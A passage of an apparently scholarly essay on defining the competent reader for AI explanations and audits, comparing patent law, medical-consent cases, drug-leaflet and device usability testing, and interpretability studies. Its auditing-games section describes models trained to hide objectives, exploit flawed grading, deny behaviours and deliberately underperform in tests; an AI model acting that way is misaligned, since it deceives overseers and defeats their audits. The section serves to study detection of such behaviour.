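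Holbrook and Janis's most important objection is that choosing a less knowledgeable reader is a policy decision to make inventors disclose more, not a neutral description, and that Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen needed to justify it. Holbrook and Janis would use the same imagined person to judge both obviousness and disclosure, but a "reasonable competitor" to decide what a patent covers.

They agree that courts neglect the skilled person and criticise the Supreme Court for doing so in *Amgen*. The Court compared Amgen's antibodies with inventions in much older cases, including the telegraph and the light bulb, but did not work out how much an antibody researcher could do unaided. The decision therefore gives little guidance on how capable the reader should be.

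Golden (2024), in *The Patent Act and the Artisan Perspective*, suggests that judges may write so little about the level of skill because the parties submit little on it. Parties often agree on the level, or believe that their disagreement won't affect the result. They have limited pages and trial time, and may sensibly spend them on documents that show what people in the field knew. Even if a court decides that the skilled person has a degree in mechanical engineering and four years' experience designing tractor ploughs, a judge who has never designed a plough still doesn't know what that person would understand.

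Golden also notes that the US statute uses two phrases. An invention must not be obvious to "a person having ordinary skill", but the description has to enable "any person skilled in the art". Courts treat the phrases as equivalent. Read literally, "any" could mean that the patent need only enable the most skilled person in the field, or that it has to enable even the least skilled. Golden prefers the second reading, because knowledge spreads more reliably if many people can use it. But Golden doubts that explaining how to make an invention to people who only want to use it would justify longer patents.

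The objections to using different imagined readers for different questions are fairly strong in patent law, where the same court may have to answer both questions about the same invention. They are weaker for AI, because the recruiter, the applicant and the auditor are different people with different tasks, and a rule that assumed they all had the same ability would be wrong about at least two of them. In both fields, though, credentials don't establish what a reader can do, as Golden's plough designer illustrates.

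### Set by the profession or by the recipient

A rule-maker who has chosen the reader must also decide who sets the standard. Courts applying English and Scottish medical law have given two answers in disputes about what doctors must tell patients.

John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy at an English psychiatric hospital in 1954. The doctor gave him no relaxant drug and did little to restrain him, and the convulsions fractured his hip sockets. Nobody had warned him of this risk. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to give relaxant drugs, restrain patients or warn them of the risk. In *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted as proper. The jury found for the hospital.

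For warnings, this test let doctors decide how much patients needed to know. This has some merit because doctors know which risks are real, and a patient who hears about every remote complication may miss the serious one. But doctors have no special knowledge of how much a particular risk matters to a patient's life.

Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to produce large babies. There was a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, because the chance of serious harm to the baby was very small and she thought women who heard about the problem would choose a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

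In *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternative treatments. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The Court added that doctors don't fulfil this duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she can't be expected to grasp.

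*Montgomery* therefore combines an imagined patient with a real one. The imagined patient gives doctors a predictable minimum, and the real patient can raise it by asking a question or mentioning a worry. An employer who sends thousands of identical rejection letters can't learn much about each reader, but could meet a higher standard for an applicant who replies.

Later cases applied *Bolam* to some questions and *Montgomery* to others. In *Duce v. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust* (2018), the English Court of Appeal said that medical experts determine which risks a doctor should have known about, while the court decides whether those risks were material enough to disclose.

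In *McCulloch v. Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court made a similar division for treatments. It gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments, of which a doctor considers only four reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement, the doctor must tell the patient about the four, including their advantages, disadvantages and material risks, but doesn't have to mention the other six.

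The same division would work well for many explanations of AI decisions. Engineers are the right people to say which influences on a score they can reliably measure, but they have no special authority over which of these an applicant would want to know about, or whether he can understand the letter. The comprehension-audit tier that requires only the industry's prevailing understanding of a model's internals resembles *Bolam*, and it is easier to defend as a standard for what engineers can find out than for what they should tell others.

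*McCulloch* also shows how this division can go wrong. A profession that decides which options are reasonable can leave one off the list before the patient can judge whether it matters. An employer's engineers might similarly dismiss the effect of career breaks as too small or uncertain to report. *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) provides a partial safeguard in English law by letting a judge reject a body of professional opinion that doesn't withstand logical analysis. An AI regulator would need a similar power to question the engineers' list.

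### The missing counterweight

Patent law gives an applicant a reason not to exaggerate the reader's ability. None of these patent scholars discusses AI audits, but their work suggests that a rule that only requires an AI system to be understandable provides no such reason.

Suppose a patent has to pass two tests, one for adequate description and one for non-obviousness, and the results are independent. The owner's chance of passing both is the product of the two separate chances. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

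| Ability claimed for the reader | Chance that the description is adequate | Chance that the invention is not obvious | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Ordinary | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Exceptional | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |

The owner does best to claim that the imagined reader has ordinary ability, but an AI developer is tested only on its description, so it does best to claim that the reader is exceptionally capable. It could say that its overseers are experts in statistics and model internals, and it would then face no disadvantage from supplying documents that only such experts could use.

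Patent law discourages owners from assuming too capable a reader, but this pressure is weaker in practice than in the table. An owner whose invention is plainly surprising risks little by claiming a brilliant reader, and courts seldom examine the assumed level of skill closely. Still, a patent owner in court faces an opponent with good reason to dispute a convenient level. In an audit, there may be nobody whose job is to argue for a less capable reader.

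This gives patent law another reason to be careful about splitting the skilled person into one who reads the description and one who judges obviousness. If the parties could argue separately about how capable each one is, a patent owner could claim a brilliant reader for the description and a dull one for obviousness. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen's version would partly prevent this, because it would set the know-how of the description's reader lower by law. An AI rule has only the reader of the description, so it needs at least as much protection against exaggerated claims about that reader's ability.

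Some AI providers can lose customers by assuming a highly capable reader. If the maker of a hiring tool says that its overseers need a degree in statistics, employers without statisticians may buy a simpler tool. But the requirement will deter them only if they believe that someone will check whom they put in charge. Frontier developers don't face this risk when they present evidence about a model's internals, because their customers don't have to employ the people who read it.

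A regulator could discourage developers from assuming too capable a reader by holding them to the abilities they claim for others. If a developer says that an overseer could spot an unfair penalty for career breaks in the tool's logs, it could not later argue that the penalty was unforeseeable, because it had the same logs and should have looked. As in the obviousness test, assuming a more capable reader would make one argument easier and another harder. The developer could more easily argue that its tool is understandable, but would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

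This disadvantage might be small, however. A developer's own engineers usually know more about a system than any overseer, so a court may already expect them to find whatever an expert overseer could. The penalty would also come only after someone had discovered the harm, and a developer under pressure to release a product may not worry much about a later penalty.

It would be safer for the regulator, rather than the developer, to decide how capable the imagined reader should be. The regulator could then require developers who want to assume a more expert reader to justify the difference. The Commission already places a similar burden on providers who claim that their audience will obviously recognise a chatbot.

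The developer should also have to show that enough independent people have the ability it assumes in its reader. The skilled person in patent law can be imaginary because nobody has to fill that role, but real people have to oversee an AI system. If the only people who can follow the developer's evidence work for the developer or its competitors, experts may be able to understand the system while nobody independent can oversee it.

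## Whether qualified readers reach the same conclusion

Suppose a regulator gives two independent experts the same hiring tool, access and deadline. One reports that the tool penalises career breaks, and the other that it penalises short CVs, which people with career breaks often have. Both experts meet the regulator's definition of a skilled reader, so the regulator can't use that definition to decide which report to act on.

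If qualified readers often disagree, a provider can evade the definition by hiring the expert whose account suits it best. Some researchers conclude that evidence is of little use in an audit unless competent readers interpret it the same way. Others think a system can have several good explanations, and that disagreement matters only if it would change what someone predicts or does.

### Two explanations of one small network

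Specialists have disagreed even about very simple systems. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a neural network performed the same calculation. The network had learned to combine permutations, which is like working out the order of five cards after two known shuffles.

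*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) concluded that the network sorted the permutations into families called cosets. The other study explained the network through representations, which describe permutations as matrices. A third paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), found that both had correctly identified properties of individual neurons, but neither had explained precisely how the neurons combined to produce an answer. A regulator who relied on either study would have had an incomplete explanation, with no indication that anything was missing.

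There may also be no single correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible sub-network, and they found 85 that performed the task perfectly on their own. These had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each as a series of logical steps. That makes about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible, and researchers can't choose between them using the field's usual criteria. Large language models may behave differently, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

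### Thousands of ways to analyse one model

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this kind of disagreement would affect a provider's documentation. The study concerns circuits, which are parts of a neural network that researchers identify as responsible for particular behaviours. To find a circuit, researchers treat the model as components joined by connections, estimate how much the model's answer would change if they replaced the signal on each connection, and keep the connections with the largest estimated effects.

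Mahale analysed GPT-2 small, an old language model with 156 such components and 32,491 connections, on a standard task. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom handed a bag to", the model should continue with "Anna". An analyst who wants to find the circuit for this task has to make seven choices:

- how to score the importance of a connection (7 options)
- what to put in place of a removed signal (7)
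- how to make the altered prompts that some replacements come from (4)
- how to measure the circuit's performance (4)
- how strict to be when deciding the circuit's size (3)
- which version of the prompt to use (2)
- which random sample of prompts to use (5)

Mahale took every option from published work, so a competent analyst could defend any of them. Only five of the seven kinds of replacement use altered prompts, so the choices of replacement and prompt alteration give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. The total is 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications, or complete sets of choices. Mahale registered this plan and the pass marks before the main run.

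A software library error crashed one of the seven scoring methods every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, the rule for deciding circuit size accepted no circuit. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit and a claim about the model.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might include in its Annex IV documentation. The standard statement for overseers gives the layers that contribute most (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Statements for people affected by a decision, who may have a right to an explanation under Article 86, begin with the part of the prompt that mattered most.

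### The flip rate and the filing criterion

The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements. If *N* specifications produce statements and *n_c* of them produce statement *c*, the flip rate is:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n_c*(*n_c* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

Suppose five of ten analysts attribute a model's behaviour to the early layers, three to the late layers and two to the middle layers. The sum is 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28, and *N*(*N* − 1) is 10 × 9 = 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or about 69%. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because 31 of the 45 possible pairs disagree.

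Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2% for the standard overseer statement. The most common of the nine statements was "early layers, distributed", which came from 41.1% of the specifications, followed by "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Two competent analysts could therefore easily tell a regulator that the same behaviour comes from opposite ends of the model.

Mahale proposes that a provider should be able to file a claim only if the most common statement's share is at least 1 − α, where α is the regulator's tolerance for disagreement. Tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% require shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. No version of the statements passed, even at the loosest tolerance:

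| Statement for | Detail | Different statements | Flip rate | Share of the most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers | Low | 3 | 57.3% | 47.9% |
| Overseers | Standard | 9 | 73.2% | 41.1% |
| Overseers | High | 12 | 76.8% | 41.1% |
| Affected people | Low | 2 | 39.5% | 72.9% |
| Affected people | Standard | 4 | 66.0% | 48.8% |
| Affected people | High | 8 | 67.4% | 47.9% |

The criterion is practical because a regulator can apply it without deciding which analytic settings are correct. The provider declares the range of defensible settings, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and reports how many of the results agree.

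But the table also shows that a provider could get around the criterion by being vague. Agreement is highest for the least detailed statement to affected people, and a statement that "the behaviour arises somewhere in the model" would get a share of 100%. A provider could also raise the share by declaring only a few similar settings. A regulator who adopted the criterion would have to set a minimum level of detail and check the range of settings declared.

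### How much of the disagreement is about size

If all analysts used the same measure of performance, the flip rate would fall from 73.2% to 59.4%. Standardising any of the other six choices would leave it above 70%. The most demanding control leaves size out of the statement and compares only circuits with the same number of connections. This reduces the flip rate to 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold that Mahale set in advance.

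The large drop suggests that the 73.2% figure overstates how much experts would disagree. About 60% of the circuits had either 10 connections or 10,000, and circuits that differ so much in size unsurprisingly produce different descriptions. The smallest circuits also got only about 51% of the test examples right, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve. Many analysts would notice this and not file the result.

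The 27.1% figure probably understates the disagreement because it averages in 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections. At each of those sizes, every circuit led to the same statement, but so did every random selection of that many connections, so this agreement provides no information about the model. For circuits with 100 to 2,000 connections, the flip rate was between 43% and 58%, even when the circuits were the same size.

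At a fixed size, the discovered circuits did better than random ones, with a flip rate of 27.5% on the standard statement compared with 42.3%. But a provider needs evidence that is much better than random.

The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model. Mahale alone chose how to translate circuits into statements, and another mapping might have produced more or less agreement. The analysts were also simulated, with every combination of settings given equal weight, whereas real analysts tend to use familiar defaults, compare several methods and discuss odd results with colleagues. Nobody has yet run the obvious follow-up, in which several human teams separately analyse the same model and write the statement they would file.

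*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports that small changes in data or settings lead to very different circuits, and calls on researchers to routinely report how stable their circuits are. *CIRCUS* (2026) suggests partly remedying this by repeating the analysis under many settings and separating the connections that keep appearing from those that depend on the analyst's choices.

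### Auditors who look for a planted objective

Mahale's study can measure agreement but can't establish which analysts were right, because nobody knows the true explanation. Auditing games avoid this problem because researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, which auditors then try to find without being told what it is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues found the model's hidden objective. The model had learned to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how its training graded it. This produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips, and the auditors had to work out the single motive behind them. The result is encouraging, but four teams are too few to estimate how often qualified auditors agree.

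Such games are difficult to run with enough people because auditors vary in skill and nobody can play the same game again after learning the answer. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make generative AI systems fail. Thirty-five never succeeded, with or without AI help, while AI help raised the success rate of 30 others.

Researchers have therefore given the 2025 game to AI auditors, which can start again with no memory of the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single AI agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, so more effort helped a lot even though the auditors were no more skilled.

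### Access changes who succeeds

These agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools to inspect its internals. Anthropic found that the data search and these tools were key to winning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the earlier tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data that caused it. Without access to that data, an AI auditor won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

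A new tool raised this to between 12% and 15%. The tool uses one copy of a language model to describe the target model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. An auditor can read the descriptions for clues about the hidden motive.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested access more broadly with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

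With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which used another AI to write many varied texts for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. Tools that inspected or altered the internals helped with some models and made results worse with others. One of these, meant to make models more honest, led them to report faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on false leads.

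Success also depended on how the behaviour had been trained into the model. Averaged over all the tools, it ranged from 51.3% for the easiest type of training to 22.2% for the hardest. A regulator can't know in advance which type a real hidden behaviour would resemble.

Some systems can be audited with much less access. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, and mixed them with eight unaltered ones. An AI auditor that could only submit invented patients and see the predictions found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. In a side test on two of the unaltered models, giving the auditor the weights added little.

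How much access and effort a rule should allow a skilled auditor depends on the system. A stroke model takes 25 inputs and responds to every query in the same way, while a chat model accepts any text and may have learned to conceal what the auditor is looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which access to behaviour alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

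### Readers can agree and be wrong

High agreement doesn't show that readers are right, as some AuditBench results illustrate. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds inside the model, and in 15 with a tool that writes many different openings for the model's replies.

If every run counts simply as a success or a failure, the flip-rate formula gives 12.5%, 53.3% and 12.5%. The auditors agreed just as much when nearly all of them failed as when nearly all succeeded, and a better tool first made them disagree more. (The failed runs may have named different wrong behaviours, so their real disagreement was probably higher.)

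The runs in Liu and Yang's study agreed even more closely. The auditor examined every model three times, and the three runs gave the same result for each of the 24 flawed models. All three found the flaw in 23 of them and missed it in the other, which treated a known risk factor as protective. A simple program written for the purpose did find that flaw.

Three runs of the same AI system are a poor substitute for three independent auditors because the runs tend to make the same mistakes. If two auditors each miss 10% of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 1%. If they always make the same mistakes, a second audit adds nothing. Human experts who trained together or use the same software may also share mistakes, though to a lesser degree.

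Readers can also agree because their descriptions are too vague to be wrong. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examining an ordinary model correctly concluded that it had no hidden quirk only about half the time. The main distraction was a vague, harmless-sounding goal that could fit most models. Several auditors could easily agree on a goal like that.

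### Readers can disagree and predict the same behaviour

Readers can also disagree without any of them being wrong. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits that five language models use to copy a sequence of words. They varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, as if the models had specialised, but connections from one circuit generally worked for the other words too. In the four larger models, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of their performance. A network can often do the same job by several routes, and the result of a search depends on which route it selects.

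The best objection to Mahale's study is that analysts with different circuits might still understand the model equally well. Mahale replies that the circuits didn't behave alike. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% or less of their connections, and two circuits were right on the same test examples hardly more often than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

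The reply is good but not decisive. The smallest circuits were close to guessing, so they could hardly have agreed with one another. The largest were right about 95% of the time, and pairs agreed on 92% of examples. They made different mistakes, but any of them would have given much the same answer to someone who only wanted to know what the model normally does.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar, pragmatic view that explanations don't need to be unique if they help people predict or control a system. An audit could apply this by comparing experts' predictions instead of their wording. The two experts who examined the hiring tool could each predict how it will score a set of new CVs. If the tool penalises career breaks, filling a gap without lengthening the CV should raise the applicant's score. If it penalises short CVs, that change should make no difference, but adding more detail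 about an old job should help. The regulator can then test the CVs on which the experts' predictions differ.

If both experts predicted every result correctly, a recruiter could safely use either explanation for applicants like those. The experts might still disagree about unusual CVs that nobody had tested, and an explanation can also pass a narrow test while misleading people. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* describes a version of Anthropic's kind of tool that started its training on implausible descriptions. Another AI could reconstruct the model's internal activity from this version's descriptions nearly as accurately as from the normal version's, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A human auditor who believed them would have been badly misinformed.

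## Testing comprehension on real readers

When a regulator asks two experts to predict how the hiring tool will score new CVs, it is testing their understanding. Regulators of medicines and medical devices have tested ordinary people in a similar way for years. A judge usually has to imagine how an average consumer would understand an egg label, but a drug company in the EU has to show its leaflet to real people and find out how they understand it.

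### The 16 out of 20 rule for medicine leaflets

For every medicine authorised since 30 October 2005, EU law has required the leaflet in the box to reflect consultations with target patient groups. The law doesn't specify a method, but the European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one in detail. The guideline is still in use. Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED, tells companies to read it alongside HALMED's own rules in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026).

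The company individually interviews at least 20 people who resemble the patients the medicine is for, and nobody takes the test twice. It leaves out doctors, nurses and pharmacists. It tries to include people who find written information difficult or don't use documents at work, because a leaflet that the least able readers can use will help everyone.

An interview lasts no more than 45 minutes and usually covers 12 to 15 questions. The interviewer words the questions differently from the leaflet and asks them in a different order, so that participants can't answer by matching phrases. They have to find the relevant passage, explain it in their own words and describe what they would do. The Commission forbids easy questions written to guarantee a pass.

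For each question, 90% of participants should find the information, and 90% of those should understand it. That works out to 81%, or 16.2 people out of 20, which the Commission rounds to 16. The company can't average its results across questions, so a good score on storage doesn't make up for a bad one on side effects.

However, a different 16 people may succeed on each question, so a pass doesn't show how many understood the whole leaflet. If 80% of readers could answer each of 15 questions, and success on one was unrelated to success on another, only 3.5% would answer all 15. The real share is probably higher, because good readers tend to do well throughout.

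Companies revise the leaflet between rounds of interviews, so the method is good at finding and fixing faults. But they normally test it in only one language and rely on careful translation for the others.

### What a sample of readers can prove

Sixteen successes out of 20 is weak evidence about how other patients would do. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with that result, is about 56% to 94%. If the true rate were 56%, a test of 20 people would produce 16 or more successes only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 94%, 16 or fewer successes would be equally rare. The company can say that its leaflet met the Commission's mark, but not that 80% of patients understand it.

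The rule also produces both false passes and false failures. A question that only 70% of patients could answer would still get 16 correct answers about 24% of the time. If 90% of patients could answer each of 12 questions, the leaflet would still fail on at least one of them about 41% of the time, assuming the results were independent.

A provider that wants to claim a minimum level of comprehension can test readers and allow no failures. The formula for comprehension audits also gives the number of readers, *n*, that it needs to claim with 95% confidence that at least a share *p* understand:

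*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*p*), rounded up

For 80% comprehension, this gives 13.4, so the provider needs 14 readers. For 90% it gives 28.4, or 29 readers. Allowing one failure takes a larger sample:

| Claim supported with 95% confidence | Readers needed with no failures | Readers needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% understand | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% understand | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% understand | 59 | 93 |

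If all 14 readers in a test understand a document, that doesn't support a claim that at least 90% of its readers will, because a document that only 85% of people understood would get the same result about 10% of the time. A perfect result from 29 readers does support the claim, but up to a tenth of the document's readers may still not understand it.

Requiring every reader to understand also means that good documents often fail. A document that 95% of people understood would fail the 14-reader test about half the time and the 29-reader test about 77% of the time. A regulator that wants a demanding but fair test should use more readers and allow a few of them to misunderstand.

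These figures assume that the provider picks its readers at random from the people who will use the document, and decides beforehand how many to test. A provider that keeps testing new groups until one gets everything right has proved very little, so it should have to report every attempt.

### Low literacy and clinical risk

In the United States, the FDA sometimes requires a comprehension study before a company can sell a drug without a prescription. Under its regulations, ordinary people, "including individuals of low comprehension", must be likely to understand the label.

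FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends that companies include people with limited literacy in their studies in proportion to their share of US adults. Companies measure these participants' reading with a validated test, because years of schooling are an unreliable guide. They should also recruit enough of them to report their results separately. Suppose a fifth of readers have limited literacy and only half of them understand a warning, compared with 90% of everyone else. Overall comprehension would be 82%, which looks acceptable but hides the low comprehension among readers with limited literacy.

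Before the study starts, the company identifies the most important messages and sets a target for each, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. It meets a target only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of readers who answer correctly is above that target. With a target of 80% and 20 readers, all 20 would have to answer correctly, because 19 correct answers give a lower limit of about 75%. With 200 readers, 172 correct answers (86%) would be enough.

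This is a better model for AI notices than a single pass mark. Misremembering the name of the hiring software does an applicant no harm, but he may lose his only chance to correct a mistake if he misses the deadline for a complaint.

The FDA also advises interviewers to ask readers why they chose an answer, because a reader has a 50% chance of guessing whether it is okay for a pregnant woman to take a drug. The agency warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who are unsure pick it as the responsible thing to say. "Ask a colleague to review the score" would tempt recruiters in the same way.

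### Watching people use medical devices

The FDA acknowledges that a comprehension study can't show what people will do at home, so it wants medical device companies to watch people use their devices. These tests focus on critical tasks, which Fiala and Maiorana (2026) define in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* as those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all.

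FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends testing a device with at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Nurses and patients are distinct groups if they use the device differently or know different things about it. The company's employees almost never qualify as participants. Participants receive the training that real users would get, then wait at least an hour, and sometimes days, before the test so that they have time to forget some of it.

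Observers record errors and close calls, then interview the participants. Interviews alone aren't enough, because a person may make several errors without noticing any. But watching can't easily show whether a nurse knows never to use a device in an oxygen-rich room, so the practical way to check is to ask her an open question.

The FDA chose 15 because that many people will probably reveal most of a design's faults. In a 2003 experiment that it cites, groups of 15 found an average of 97% of the known problems in a piece of software, and never fewer than 90%. The agency cares about why each error happened and whether a better design would prevent it, and it doesn't treat 15 as a pass mark. Even if all 15 participants perform a task correctly, the result supports a claim of only about 82% success, and 46% of such tests would miss a fault that affects 5% of users. The FDA revised the guidance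 in August 2026, but according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), it still expects companies to test each distinct group of users.

People can also understand an instruction and ignore it. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, participants testing a blood glucose meter read the warning about infection, understood it and still didn't disinfect their fingers, explaining, "that's just not how I do it". A recruiter might know that the hiring tool misreads career breaks and approve its rankings anyway.

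### Formulas that test nobody

A readability formula is much cheaper than any of these tests. The widely used Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence "Your score fell because of the gap in your work history" has 11 words and 14 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 4.29 + 15.02 − 15.59, or about 3.7. The grade stays the same if the employer replaces "fell" with "rose", which makes the sentence false, or shuffles the words into nonsense.

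Long words and sentences make many texts harder to understand, so a bad readability score is a good reason to rewrite. The FDA, for example, asks companies drafting a label to aim for a fourth- or fifth-grade reading level, and no higher than eighth, before they test the label on people.

Even a careful human review can miss what readers find hard. The European Medicines Agency publishes summaries of its decisions for the public, and a patient reviews each one for readability and plain language. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* reports that when researchers tested one summary on members of the public, they had difficulty finding and understanding its key messages. The researchers added new headings, replaced technical words and split long sentences, and the revised version performed well.

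### Three ways to evaluate an AI explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted methods of evaluating interpretability into three kinds.

*Application-grounded* evaluation uses real people doing the real task. Recruiters might use the hiring tool's explanations to shortlist actual applicants, while researchers count how many of the tool's errors the recruiters catch. This kind of evaluation provides the most convincing evidence but is also the most expensive.

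*Human-grounded* evaluation gives real people, often laypeople instead of experts, a simpler task. Volunteers might read an explanation of the tool and predict the score it would give an invented CV.

*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no human participants. Researchers choose a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as how few factors a model uses, and score the model on it. Readability formulas score text in much the same way.

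Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a stand-in for human testing most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it. That validation needs to be checked for each new group of readers, because a two-factor formula might help a statistician but confuse an applicant.

Real tasks can also be misleading tests of understanding. A recruiter may do well with the hiring tool because the tool is good or because she is already good at hiring. A test therefore has to separate her understanding of the system from her prior knowledge and from the work the system did for her.

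### Predicting what the system will do

The most direct test of comprehension is whether a reader can predict the system's behaviour. In forward simulation, the reader sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines it, the reader sees one complete case with its explanation and predicts what the system would do if the case were different.

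In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tried the second method on 28 people. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations can help people understand a model better. The human results support that only weakly, since a gain of two points in so small a study may well be chance. The increase in confidence is much clearer, so readers' own opinions are again a poor guide to how well they understand.

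Some participants succeeded by assuming that the model would give the same answer again. This works well when the new question is nearly the same as the old one. Without explanations, people predicted 82% of answers correctly when the alteration only changed a word, such as "all" to "some". When the alteration reversed an assumption behind the question, they predicted 36%, which is worse than chance. A tester could therefore raise or lower the score substantially by choosing which alterations to use.

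A human reader can also do the system's task herself and give her own answer as the prediction, a shortcut that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* found in AI readers. If a recruiter and the hiring tool agree about 85% of applicants, her own opinion will predict 85% of its decisions. The paper recommends including extra test cases that the system gets wrong. If the tool disagrees with the recruiter in half of the test cases, her own opinion will predict only 50% of its decisions.

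The same explanation can help one reader and mislead another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models trained to explain their own behaviour. Their explanations helped weak AI readers predict what the models would do but made strong AI readers less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Nobody has shown that people respond in the same way, but a provider should still test its explanations on the readers it expects.

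### Spotting errors

An examiner can also give a recruiter 20 of the tool's rankings, including five with planted faults, and ask which are wrong. If the examiner counts only the faults she finds, she can get full marks by marking all 20 as wrong.

He can prevent this by subtracting the share of good rankings she rejects from the share of faults she finds. Rejecting everything then scores 100% − 100%, or zero. If she finds four of the five faults and rejects three of the 15 good rankings, she scores 80% − 20%, or 60%.

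She could still do well by noticing impossible dates and misspelled job titles, which any careful reader would catch. The planted errors should be ones this tool tends to make, such as treating parental leave as unemployment.

The examiner also has to decide what counts as catching an error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments, distinguishes between doubting an AI's answer, checking it and relying on it. A recruiter who says she doubts a ranking but still approves it does not protect anyone from its errors.

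As with the X-rays, an explanation may not improve this skill. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a study of visual puzzles in which adding an explanation to the AI's prediction raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

### Knowing when to intervene

Overseers are rarely certain that an output is wrong, so they also have to judge when a doubt is worth acting on. Suppose that wrongly rejecting a good applicant costs the employer ten times as much as a second review. The recruiter should ask for a review whenever the chance of a wrongful rejection is above 10%. To estimate that chance, she needs to know where the tool is likely to fail as well as how often.

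*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment that could be adapted to test this. Its 577 participants first watched an AI make errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of tasks, with the errors falling on either the easy tasks or the hard ones. The researchers then measured how much the participants relied on the AI. People tend to expect a machine to fail on tasks they find hard themselves, but modern AI can fail on easy ones. An overseer who follows that intuition will therefore intervene on the wrong tasks.

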